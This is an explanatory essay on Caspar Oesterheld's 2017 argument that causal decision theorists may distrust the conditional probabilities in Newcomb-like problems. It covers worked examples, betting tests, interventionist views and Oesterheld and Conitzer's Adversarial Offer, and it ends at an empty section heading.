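# Oesterheld's 2017 Defense of Evidential Decision Theory and Its Place in the Work on Multiverse-Wide Cooperation

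## The two decision theories and the question Oesterheld asked

*Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?* is a short essay that Caspar Oesterheld posted on 16 May 2017 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making. It concerns a dispute between two rules in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given her beliefs and goals. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed the probability of anything the act cannot influence. The two agree in most everyday decisions, but they differ when an act is a sign of something good that it does not cause. Philosophers have argued for half a century about what to do in such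 cases.

Most of that argument takes the probabilities in the puzzles for granted and concerns what a rational agent should do with them. Oesterheld asked whether some people on the causal side really believe those probabilities. He was then at the Foundational Research Institute, the predecessor of the Center on Long-Term Risk according to the center's *Overview* of its related research. Three months later he published *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), a long paper that relies heavily on evidential reasoning.

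### Two ways to value an act

Followers of both theories value an act by multiplying the utility of its outcome in each possible state of the world by a probability, then adding up the products. They disagree about which probability to use.

The conditional probability P(s|a) is the probability of state s given that act a is taken. It equals P(s and a) divided by P(a), provided P(a) is not zero. It measures how strongly a counts as evidence for s, even if a does not cause s. Paul Weirich's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causal Decision Theory*, gives the example of someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. Heads on the next toss is now more probable, although one toss has no effect on another. The unconditional probability P(s) is the probability of s before the agent takes her own choice into account.

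With u(a,s) for the utility of doing a in state s, and with states that the act cannot influence, the two formulas are:

EDT: expected utility of a = the sum over all s of P(s|a) × u(a,s)

CDT: expected utility of a = the sum over all s of P(s) × u(a,s)

Causal decision theory has several more refined versions. Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter that an agent should use the probability of the conditional "if I did a, then s would be the case". David Lewis later used the probabilities of complete hypotheses about what does and does not depend on the agent's acts. For a state that is already fixed when the agent chooses, both versions reduce to the second formula.

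An example from Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows why a decision theory might use probabilities conditional on the act. A student concludes that she should not study because, whether she passes her exam or fails it, she will have had more fun if she did not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as equally likely either way. Suppose she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she does not, and her utilities are 1 for a dull pass, −8 for a dull failure, 5 for a fun pass and −2 for a fun failure. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1, and not studying has −0.6. A causal decision theorist accepts this reasoning, because studying is a cause of passing. The two theories can disagree when the probability of an outcome differs between acts but the acts do not cause the difference.

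### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent sees two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted she would one-box. She knows all this, and nothing she does now can change what is in the box.

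| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and let utility be proportional to money. The evidential calculation is

one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

two boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

so an evidential decision theorist takes one box. She does not need a predictor anywhere near this good. With these prizes, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough.

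The causal calculation uses the unconditional probability p that the million is there. Taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × p. Taking both has an expected value of $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so the agent doesn't need to work out what p is.

People on each side tend to find their answer obvious. One-boxers point out that most people who take one box leave with a million, while most who take two leave with a thousand. Schwarz presents the case for two-boxing by imagining a friend who has looked inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would leave the agent better off. The friend would signal "both" whether the box is full or empty, so the agent can take both boxes without a signal or a friend to send it.

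### The general form

Oesterheld set up his question for a whole class of such cases, which he called Newcomb-like problems. There are two acts, a1 and a2, and two states, s1 and s2. Whatever the state, a2 gives the better outcome:

u(a2,s1) > u(a1,s1) and u(a2,s2) > u(a1,s2)

Decision theorists say in this case that a2 dominates a1. The act has no causal influence on the state, yet a1 is evidence for the state one would rather be in:

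P(s1|a1) > P(s1|a2) and u(a1,s1) > u(a2,s2)

If these last two differences are large enough, a1 has the higher conditional expected utility in spite of being the dominated act. (EDT and CDT can also disagree without dominance. Oesterheld assumed it for simplicity.)

How large is large enough? The answer is easiest to see when a2 is better than a1 by the same amount d in both states. Let D be how much better s1 is than s2 for someone who has taken a given act. Then a1 comes out ahead by EDT's formula exactly when

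[P(s1|a1) − P(s1|a2)] × D > d

In the Newcomb case above, the bracket is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, D is $1,000,000 and d is $1,000. The left side is therefore $800,000, and subtracting d gives $799,000, the difference between the two evidential values. A causal decision theorist uses the same P(s1) for both acts, so the bracket is zero and a2's expected value is higher by d.

The form covers cases without an uncanny predictor. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners each decide whether to confess, and each gets a shorter sentence by confessing whatever the other does. Schwarz supposes that the partners think alike, so that each is 80% confident that the other will choose as she does. They get 5 years each if both confess and 1 year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she gets 0 years and the other gets 8. A prisoner should then expect 4 years if she confesses and 2.4 if she stays silent.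 An evidential decision theorist stays silent and a causal one confesses.

Another family of cases, medical Newcomb problems, replaces the predictor with a hidden condition. In the best known, the smoking lesion, smoking does not cause cancer, but an underlying condition causes both cancer and the urge to smoke. In Schwarz's version, smoking adds 1 unit of utility, cancer subtracts 10, and the chance of cancer is 80% for a smoker and 20% for a non-smoker. Smoking then has a conditional expected utility of −7 and abstaining −2, so evidential decision theory seems to recommend abstaining, even though smoking is pleasant and does no harm. Many people think this is clearly wrong, including some who would take one box in Newcomb's problem.

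### A bet between the act and the outcome

Oesterheld asks whether an agent who has acted, but has not yet seen the state, assigns s1 the conditional probability that the problem specifies. The usual discussion ignores this stage.

He proposed to find out by asking how she would bet. This rests on an analysis of belief that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains that, on this analysis, someone believes a proposition to degree p if she would buy or sell, at a price of p, a bet worth 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. The analysis has known defects. For example, Ramsey observed that placing a bet can change the opinion it was supposed to measure. A common repair is to ask what price the person regards as fair, whether or not she then bets, and Oesterheld's test requires only that price.

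Suppose that after the agent says "both boxes" to the 90% predictor, but before anyone opens the opaque box, a bystander shows her a ticket that pays $100 if the million is inside. The ticket is worth $10 if she uses the conditional probability, P(million|two boxes) = 0.1, and $50 if she still holds an unconditional probability of one half.

With this predictor, the unconditional probability of the million is 0.9 times the probability that she one-boxes plus 0.1 times the probability that she two-boxes. That equals one half only if she thought herself equally likely to do either. Once she has taken both boxes, she knows what she chose, and conditioning, the standard rule for learning from evidence, requires her to replace P(s) with P(s|a2). If she still prices the ticket at $50, either she has failed to update or she never accepted that the 90% applied to her.

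CDT is a rule for choosing, and it doesn't require a causal decision theorist to price the ticket at $50. She can consistently take both boxes because doing so adds $1,000, then value the ticket at $10 because her choice is bad news about the opaque box. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021), a paper on arranged bets that lose such an agent money, describes her as choosing by the probability she held before updating on her own decision, and revising it once she has acted. David Lewis, a committed two-boxer, seems to have thought the same way, and so would not have paid $50 for the ticket. In *Why Aincha Rich* he concedes of the one-boxers that "They have their millions and we have our thousands", and replies that the two-boxers were never offered a million.

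### The waiting room

Oesterheld thought that the test might give a different result in medical cases, and he worked through one that critics of EDT often bring up. People who go to the doctor are more likely to be ill than people who don't. The critics say that someone who chooses by conditional probabilities should therefore stay home to raise the probability of being well. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, lists this among the paradoxical results of putting conditional probabilities into the expected-utility formula.

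Oesterheld writes a1 for staying away from the doctor, a2 for going, and s1 for being healthy. He believed that in any realistic version the correlation vanishes once a person takes into account everything she already knows about herself, an argument known as the tickle defense. For the sake of the example, he supposed that staying away is still evidence of health given all her knowledge K: P(s1|a1,K) > P(s1|a2,K).

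Now she goes, and sits down in the waiting room. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30% of people who visit the doctor are ill, compared with 5% of those who stay at home, and that before deciding she put her own chance of illness at 10%. If she applies the stated probabilities to herself, a ticket that pays $100 if she turns out to be ill is now worth $30 to her. Oesterheld suspected that many people who find it obvious that one should see the doctor would not update this way. They would agree that visitors are more often ill, but would feel no more likely to be ill in the waiting room than they did on the street. In this example, they would still value the ticket at about $10.

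If that is what they do, their verdict is poor evidence against EDT. For a person whose probability of illness stays at 10% whether she goes or not, the bracket in the inequality above is zero, and EDT also recommends going to the doctor. One commenter under the essay made the same point about Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. A person faces either problem only if their own choice makes them more confident that they are in the good or bad state. The commenter thought this mostly doesn't happen, so people should smoke and take both boxes.

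The example is imperfect because doctors treat people, which is a good causal reason to go. A person could raise her probability of illness to 30% on sitting down and still be sure that she was right to come. We could therefore learn which probability she holds only from her price for the ticket, not from her opinion that one should go. Oesterheld offered no data on such prices. His account of what people would do in the waiting room is a guess about their psychology, though many readers can check it against their own case.

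### What Oesterheld suggested

Oesterheld hypothesized that some of the disagreement between EDT and CDT may rest on an unstated belief that the conditional probabilities in the problem description are wrong, so that one should not bet on them. He had assumed, from the way he learned Newcomb's problem, that causal decision theorists know they will probably not find the million after asking for both boxes, and would bet accordingly. He began to doubt that this held for everyone, partly from reading Pearl's account of how to predict the results of actions.

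He also guessed at how a person could hold the belief without stating it. The probabilities she states may describe how often the act and the state occurred together among people who chose without thinking about decision theory. She may sense that this correlation need not hold for someone deliberating as she is, but never adjust her stated probabilities to reflect that. Her betting odds then differ from her stated probabilities, and she chooses according to her betting odds.

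If this guess is right, people should be friendlier to EDT's answer when a problem leaves no room to doubt the correlation, even if the causal structure is the same as in the smoking lesion. Oesterheld thought they were, and one of his examples was a puzzle by Johannes Treutlein, whose conversations with him had shaped the essay. In Treutlein's *Did EDT get it right all along?* a perfectly reliable being tells the agent that it created her after flipping a coin. On heads, it built her to take one box and put a million in it. On tails, it built her to take two boxes and left the million out. Like the lesion, the coin is a common cause of the act and the outcome, but here the being fixed the correlation by design, so the agent has no population statistics to distrust. Treutlein thought the case might lead people who would smoke in the lesion problem to take one box. He also reported that many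 respond by denying that the agent has a choice, which makes their intuitions harder to interpret. Neither he nor Oesterheld ran a survey, so the pattern is an impression.

Oesterheld made no stronger claim for the idea. He began by saying that someone had presumably discussed it before, called his reasons "data points", and ended by asking readers for their opinions and for any earlier discussions they knew of.

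## Do causal decision theorists believe the stated probabilities?

Someone who objects to using P(s|a) in a decision may think it is a bad forecast of what she will find after doing a, or she may accept the forecast but think it has no place in the choice. Critics of EDT do not always make clear which they mean. For instance, Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* calls the expected-utility formula with conditional probabilities "widely agreed to be wrong" because an agent who uses it asks how she would revise her beliefs on learning that she had acted. This objection leaves open whether the revised beliefs would be accurate. Oesterheld, who cited a companion text from the same site, was asking about people who doubt the forecast. They may think that the statistics describe other people, or that choosing is like intervening in an experiment.

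### Statistics about other people

In Arif Ahmed's version of the smoking lesion problem, a woman named Susan must decide whether to smoke. EDT seems to imply that she should abstain. Ahmed defends EDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), but he thinks she clearly should smoke, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, knows of nobody who disagrees.

The tickle defense, which Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s, is an argument that EDT tells her no such thing. Suppose that the lesion leads people to smoke only by giving them a craving (the "tickle") for cigarettes. These invented figures for 1,600 people fit cancer rates of 80% for smokers and 20% for non-smokers:

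| | Smokers who get cancer | Non-smokers who get cancer |
|---|---|---|
| People with the craving | 630 of 700 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| People without it | 10 of 100 (10%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
| Everyone | 640 of 800 (80%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |

Overall, smokers get cancer four times as often as non-smokers. Among people who crave cigarettes, though, smokers and non-smokers get cancer equally often, and the same is true among people who don't. Susan knows she has the craving, so her chance of cancer is 90% whether or not she smokes. If smoking is worth 1 to her and cancer −10, smoking has a conditional expected utility of −8 and abstaining −9, so smoking is the better choice under EDT. A ticket that pays $100 if she gets cancer is worth $90 to her both before and after she smokes.

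Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, makes the point with a causal diagram. The craving lies on the path from the gene to smoking, so holding the craving fixed has the same effect as holding the gene fixed. Susan can accept that 80% of smokers get cancer but decline to use that figure for herself, since it averages over people with and without the craving.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) gives another reason to separate population frequencies from an agent's own probabilities. It defines followers of EDT and CDT as people who maximize an average over their population. If they all know the true averages, each theory gives all its followers the same advice, so a lesion that affects neither their theory nor their beliefs cannot influence whether they smoke. It can influence only people who choose in some other way. This is close to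 Oesterheld's guess that the stated probabilities describe people who acted without thinking about decision theory.

Sjölander proposes that an agent should instead maximize her own expected utility, using a model of her own case. He observes that if the model is correct, it makes no difference whether she calculates causally or evidentially. But a correct model, in his sense, assigns probability 1 to what would actually happen to her after each act. Someone who is unsure whether she has the lesion does not have such a model, and she may still learn something from what she does.

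The tickle defense also has limits. It works if the hidden cause affects the choice through the agent's beliefs or desires and she is sufficiently aware of them. Oesterheld, who endorsed the version in section 4.3 of Ahmed's book, expected it to work in practice. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* mentions a predictor who considers both a person's inclination and whether she acts on it. Even after she has noticed her inclination, she can still learn something about the prediction by acting.

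### Choosing as an experimenter

A person who knows nothing special about her motives might still think her act breaks the correlation. In Judea Pearl's notation, P(s|do(a)) is the probability of s if someone sets a from outside, which cuts a off from its usual causes. Suppose an experimenter made each of the 1,600 people smoke or abstain on the toss of a coin. About half of the smokers and half of the abstainers would have the craving, and about half of each group would get cancer. P(cancer|do(smoke)) and P(cancer|do(abstain)) are therefore both 0.5, although P(cancer|smoke) is 0.8 and P(cancer|abstain) is 0.2.

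Oesterheld took Pearl to hold, in two passages of *Causality*, that P(s|do(a)) is the correct way to predict what happens when one acts. Someone who agrees, and who doesn't know whether she has the craving, would value the cancer ticket at $50 whether or not she smoked. With her probabilities, EDT's formula gives −4 for smoking and −5 for abstaining, so it recommends smoking, as CDT does.

Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists comes from the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. They suggested that both sides can use the evidential formula and reach different answers because they disagree about whether the agent's act is an intervention. This anticipates Oesterheld's hypothesis and may be the kind of precedent he suspected existed.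 Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extended their approach to choices that involve crystal balls and time travelers.

Oesterheld remarked in *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?* that P(s|do(a)) and P(s|a) are equal outside Newcomb-like situations. A commenter called this trivially untrue, since the point of causal inference is to characterize how the two differ. Oesterheld explained that he meant cases in which no arrow in the causal diagram points into the act, or in which the agent knows the values of everything that does point into it. An experimenter who acts on an isolated system is an example of the first case. Susan is an example of the second once she notices her craving, and both probabilities of cancer are 90% for people like her.

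The commenter accepted this but still disagreed about the meaning of "Newcomb-like", using it only for cases in which a person's decision algorithm affects the world by some route other than her decision. That excludes the smoking lesion. Oesterheld added that every real act has causes, so in theory every real problem is Newcomb-like. In practice, an agent rarely knows enough to use this. If she raises her hand, she learns that the world a year ago was such that she would raise it, but she doesn't know whether that is good news.

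Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, doubts that a person can always regard her own choice as an intervention. The causes of an agent's choice may fully determine it, and a predictor may be fallible only because she has an imperfect view of those causes. There is then no outside influence to count as an intervention. Random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles would count as one in the technical sense, but the agent doesn't control them, so they are a poor guide to what she should do.

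Stern agrees that someone facing Newcomb's problem has no reason to believe that she is intervening, because she has no reason to think herself an exception to the predictor's record. But he says a two-boxer could reply that only an intervention is a genuine choice, and that the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, so she should decide as if she were intervening even though she probably isn't. A two-boxer who says this no longer doubts the forecast, so she should expect the opaque box to be empty and bet accordingly.

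Both philosophers also show that treating an act as an intervention may not remove the correlation from a person's beliefs. In Schwarz's example an agent is evenly divided between a "high" and a "low" hypothesis about the chances. On the high hypothesis, she has a 90% chance of intervening to perform an act, and a certain outcome also has a 90% chance. On the low hypothesis both chances are 10%. The intervention and the outcome are independent on each hypothesis. But if she intervenes, she becomes 90% confident in the high hypothesis, and her probability for the outcome rises from 0.5 to

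0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

She would be choosing the act because of a correlation that she knows is not causal, exactly what the approach was supposed to prevent.

Stern adds a problem about foreknowledge. An oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight, which smoking or a serious genetic condition could explain. If she now intervenes to smoke, she considers the condition less likely, though smoking does nothing to prevent it.

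Stern's remedy for the uncertain chances is a strict view of choice, on which an agent genuinely chooses only if she has the same objective chance of taking each option just before she decides. Her act then gives her no evidence about which hypothesis is true. He finds this view attractive because it would rescue Glymour and Meek's idea, but he does not claim that it is correct. Schwarz would have the agent weight the hypotheses by the probabilities she held before considering her act. He points out that she then no longer needs interventions, and that the result is roughly the causal decision theory of David Lewis and Brian Skyrms.

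### Believing the forecast and choosing without it

In "Causal Decision Theory" (1981), Lewis insisted on unconditional probabilities, but he did not need to call the conditional ones false. He thought it irrational to choose an act for the evidence it provides. He called this managing the news and charged that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational".

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it. The correct answer to that problem is still controversial, and one can take one box for reasons other than EDT. In functional decision theory, for example, an agent asks what would follow if her decision procedure had a certain output, and the prediction depends on that output.

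They offer a new case instead. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red or green, with a 90% chance of red if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. When John sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red, and his captors then erase his memory of the round. John sees red, cannot tell which round it is, and is certain that he decides the same way every time. If he doesn't pay, he is 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he pays, either both lights are red, with the second one rigged, and the chance of torture is 90%, or the lights are green and then red, and the chance is 50%. His confidence that he will be tortured is therefore between 50% and 90%. EDT recommends paying, although paying has no effect on the coin.

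Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the calculation depends on a disputed view of how someone in John's position should update his beliefs. On one rival view, paying doesn't lower his probability of torture at all. But they accept that he would be less worried after paying, and their only objection is that this is a bad thing to spend a dollar on.

Neal makes the same combination of belief and choice explicit for Newcomb's problem. He requires that nothing a participant knows about herself should change her probability that the predictor is right, given either choice. This formalizes the comment under Oesterheld's essay that a person faces the problem only if her choice changes her mind about the million. Neal then describes a predictor who could exist today. She sorts people into categories by facts such as education or brain volume, and finds out how many in each category take one box.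 (To collect the data she has to convince an earlier group that she can already predict them.)

In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. These forecasts are correct for about 77% of the one-boxers and 77% of the two-boxers. A participant who does not know her category gets evidence about it from her choice. Before she decides, her probability that the million is there should be about 31%. It should be 77% if she takes one box and 23% if she takes both, so the expected payoffs under EDT are $770,000 and $231,000. Neal accepts these conditional probabilities and recommends taking both boxes.

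Neal's argument starts from the smoking lesion, where most people already agree with CDT. He changes the story so that everybody wants to smoke and knows the facts, and the lesion makes people more likely to adopt a decision rule that favors smoking. Susan therefore can't infer from a craving, before she decides, whether she has the lesion. Her decision to smoke really is bad news, but Neal thinks she should smoke anyway. Ahmed had called it absurd that a lesion would work through decision rules. The lesion would also have to cause smoking among people who have never heard of the correlation, and EDT and CDT give those people the same advice. Neal avoids this objection by assuming that everyone has heard of the correlation. Eells had objected that a lesion cannot affect which rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that careful people have been making mistakes about decision theory for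 decades.

A policy-maker who could choose which theory people learn might still prefer that they learn EDT. In Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem, the better choice depends on how much more likely the predictor is to forecast two-boxing if everyone follows CDT than if everyone follows EDT. With the usual prizes, EDT does better on average if the difference is more than 0.1 percentage points. Neal's participant faces a different decision, because she cannot change the prediction by changing her theory once she is in front of the boxes.

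Suppose we ask people what odds they would accept after acting and put those odds into EDT's formula. EDT's recommendation then agrees with CDT's for Susan with her craving. The two also agree for someone who sincerely expects her act to work like an experimenter's intervention, at least if she has no foreknowledge and no doubts about the chances. Oesterheld's suspicion that people second-guess the stated probabilities fits both of them, though both have reasons for doing so. It does not fit Lewis or Neal. After taking both boxes from Neal's predictor, a participant who reasons as they do would pay only $23 for a ticket that pays $100 if the million is there. With her odds, EDT's formula would still have favored taking one box.

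There is little evidence on how many two-boxers are of each kind. Neal discusses a 1992 experiment in which Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices. The participants were also told that 92% of those who took one box had found the larger prize in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. No such program existed, and the stakes were about a dollar. 65% took one box and 35% took both, but Neal finds too little information to tell whether they thought the program's accuracy applied to them. He regards private knowledge as the greatest threat to a realistic Newcomb problem. For example, a participant who has just thought of an unusual argument for taking both boxes may reasonably doubt that the predictor foresaw it.

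Neal also wonders whether people reach the intuition that Susan should smoke by reasoning causally, and whether the tickle defense is an attempt to remove causation from their reasoning afterwards. Oesterheld instead explained the intuition by saying that people don't believe the correlation applies. Asking them for their odds would help decide between the two explanations.

### Problems that leave less room for doubt

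Oesterheld had the impression that people like EDT's advice better when they cannot doubt the correlation. He based this partly on Treutlein's Coin Flip Creation problem, in which a being builds an agent according to a coin toss. A commenter on *Did EDT get it right all along?* imagined three teachers who each raise one "heads" child and one "tails" child. One teaches EDT, another CDT, and the third a theory based on the logical consequences of one's decision. Each teacher ends up with one pupil who gets the million and one who doesn't, so being taught EDT doesn't make a child more likely to get it. Treutlein answered that the being could also have arranged which teaching each child would find convincing.

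Treutlein replied to the complaint that the agent has no choice by saying that physics determines everybody's choices, including those of people in the original Newcomb problem. Critics see a difference because an ordinary deterministic agent can respond to an argument, while this one will do what the being built it to do, regardless of what anyone says.

The problem is therefore a poor test of Oesterheld's impression. It removes doubt about the correlation, but it also makes the correlation perfect and casts doubt on the agent's freedom. A reader who now prefers one box could be reacting to any of these changes. Neal's altered lesion is a better test because it changes little except how the lesion works. Neal still thinks that Susan should smoke, which counts against Oesterheld's explanation, but Neal concedes that this is an intuition and that an advocate of EDT might not share it.

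Oesterheld also mentioned two problems that philosophers devised as counterexamples to CDT. In one, Andy Egan's psychopath button, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Under CDT, he should press it if he is sure enough beforehand that he isn't a psychopath.

The other is Ahmed's betting on the past, from *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Suzie must choose between two bets on whether the distant past determined that she would now take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if it did and loses $1 if it didn't, while Bet 2 wins $1 if it did and loses $10 if it didn't. CDT recommends Bet 1 because it is better in either case, but she is certain to lose $1 if she takes Bet 1 and to win $1 if she takes Bet 2. People who side with EDT here may do so because they can no longer doubt the correlation, as Oesterheld supposed. Or they may have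 believed in such correlations all along and find CDT's advice harder to accept when it leads to a certain loss.

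## What happens when causal decision theorists are offered bets

Suzie loses her dollar only if someone can settle a bet about the distant past. A causal decision theorist can also lose money on less exotic bets, even if she believes the conditional probabilities in the problem. Oesterheld argued this in 2021 with Vincent Conitzer, his doctoral adviser; the argument does not appear in the 2017 essay. It applies to people who pass the essay's betting test. They choose by P(s), but once they have acted, they price tickets by P(s|a).

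### Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer call their main case Adversarial Offer. A buyer may buy one of two boxes, B1 or B2, for $1, or buy neither. The day before, the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy, so both boxes hold $3 if she expected him to buy neither. Buyer and seller agree that her prediction has a 75% chance of being right, and he has no coin or other random device with which to choose.

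Whichever box he buys, there is a 25% chance that it contains money. His expected gain is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

so an evidential decision theorist buys nothing.

A causal decision theorist uses unconditional probabilities instead. Let p1, p2 and p0 be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy B1, B2 or nothing. They add up to 1. B1 contains money if she predicted B2 or nothing, and B2 contains money if she predicted B1 or nothing:

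P(money in B1) = p0 + p2

P(money in B2) = p0 + p1

These two probabilities sum to 1 + p0, which is at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The corresponding box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 to him, $0.50 more than its price. This holds whatever he believes about the prediction, so under CDT he should always buy a box.

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that once the buyer has paid the dollar, he sees the deal as the seller does. He now thinks his box is 75% likely to be empty, which makes it worth $0.75. Just before choosing, he would have paid up to $1.50 for it. A moment later he would sell it for $0.80, though all he has learned since is which box he chose. He could have foreseen this before he bought the box.

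Newcomb's problem doesn't produce a loss of this kind. A two-boxer expects the opaque box to be empty, so he would not pay more than $1,000 to play. He can also say, as Lewis did, that nobody offered him the million. That excuse is weaker for the buyer, who could have declined the offer and kept his dollar. The seller also has a reason to look for causal decision theorists and make them this offer.

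### Paying to avoid the offer

EDT and CDT disagree partly about what an agent should expect from an act, so Oesterheld and Conitzer also wanted a case in which the loss is certain. A seller might try letting the buyer return his box for a small fee, but a buyer who knew about the refund might foresee wanting it and not buy the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore put the extra choice before the purchase.

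The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that for $0.20 she will cancel Tuesday's offer. She does not try to predict whether he will accept, and he cannot bind himself on Monday to a choice on Tuesday. He knows that he is a causal decision theorist and will buy a box if she offers him one. On Monday he assesses that future purchase as an outsider would, and expects to lose $0.25 on average. Paying $0.20 looks better, so he pays. He loses $0.20 for certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

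An evidential decision theorist who knew he would switch to CDT overnight would also pay on Monday, so the trouble comes from what CDT recommends on Tuesday.

Only a buyer who accepts that the 75% applies to him falls into this trap. A buyer who thought it described other people would expect to gain at least $0.50 on Tuesday, so he would refuse to pay on Monday. He might then lose money on the box, but that would be because he underestimated the seller.

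One might object that this is not a Dutch book, because the bookmaker in one is not supposed to know more than the customer. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer this objection by having a third party make the prediction, fill the boxes and give them to the seller, who never looks inside.

### Can a causal decision theorist avoid the loss?

The seller can profit by predicting the buyer only slightly better than chance, though a defender of CDT might deny that anyone could predict him well enough. A causal decision theorist always buys one of the boxes, so the seller would be right half the time by guessing. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box she expects him to leave. He values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more before choosing, but the one he buys is worth 0.45 × $2.10, or about 95 cents, on average. People are often this predictable even when it hurts them. Oesterheld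 and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. And if the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller with its source code can predict it perfectly.

Even if the buyer has a coin that the seller can't predict, CDT never gives him a positive reason to toss it, because a random choice between the boxes is worth no more than the better box. He would toss it only to break a tie, and some causal decision theorists break ties alphabetically instead. For those who do toss coins, Oesterheld and Conitzer change the setup so that the seller watches the buyer and empties both boxes if she sees him choose at random. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, so he goes back to picking a box himself.

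Oesterheld and Conitzer respond to the objection that such cases are irrelevant by arguing that Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's strength. In any case, they want a decision theory that gives good advice to predictable agents.

A more interesting defense is that the Monday and Tuesday choices conflict, but an agent may reasonably see things differently at different times. A causal decision theorist would pay to commit herself to one-boxing before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines her, but takes both boxes afterwards. Few people hold this against CDT, because by then she can no longer affect the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that EDT is dynamically inconsistent in the same way. If both boxes are transparent, an evidential decision theorist would pay to commit to one-boxing before looking, but takes both once she has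 seen what is in them, because her choice is then no longer evidence about their contents. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The buyer's view changes only because Tuesday's choice has become his present one. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit that philosophers do not yet know how much to conclude from choices spread over time, but Adversarial Offer without the opt-out involves only one choice.

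Others would change CDT, for example by requiring an act to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best to the agent once she knows she will choose it. In Adversarial Offer, neither buying a box nor declining is ratifiable. If the buyer knows he will take B1, he would rather have B2, and if he knows he will take nothing, both boxes probably hold $3, so he would rather buy one. Choosing a box by an unpredictable coin toss would be ratifiable and would earn him $0.50 on average, but it is no longer ratifiable if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomize.

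Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, is not worried by this. On the form of CDT he prefers, an act must maximize expected utility given the agent's beliefs at the time of choice, so the buyer cannot rationally decide either to buy a box or to buy nothing, and should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer can expect a profit and does better than an evidential decision theorist. If she can foresee it, no choice or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz thinks that not buying is then intuitively better, though he could understand the view that rationality does not settle the matter. His version of CDT does not recommend buying, but we would want a rule for the case where the seller can foresee the outcome, and he offers only an intuition.

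Another proposal is that on Tuesday the buyer should follow the policy he would have committed himself to on Monday. He would have committed to buying nothing, which costs less than opting out, so he avoids the certain loss. But if he has no choice to make on Monday, he still buys a box. The proposal also makes irrelevant details matter. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she must follow the policy she would have chosen at her first decision, she takes one box on Saturday only because the peppermint decision came before the scan.

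The proposal that requires the smallest change to CDT lets the buyer have several probability distributions at once, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is. If he judges each act by the distribution that is worst for it, he buys nothing. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because that adds $1,000 on every distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT", and the word "orthodox" matters because a two-boxer can escape the counterexample by giving up the assumption that a rational agent has a single probability for each state.

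### Demski's two bets

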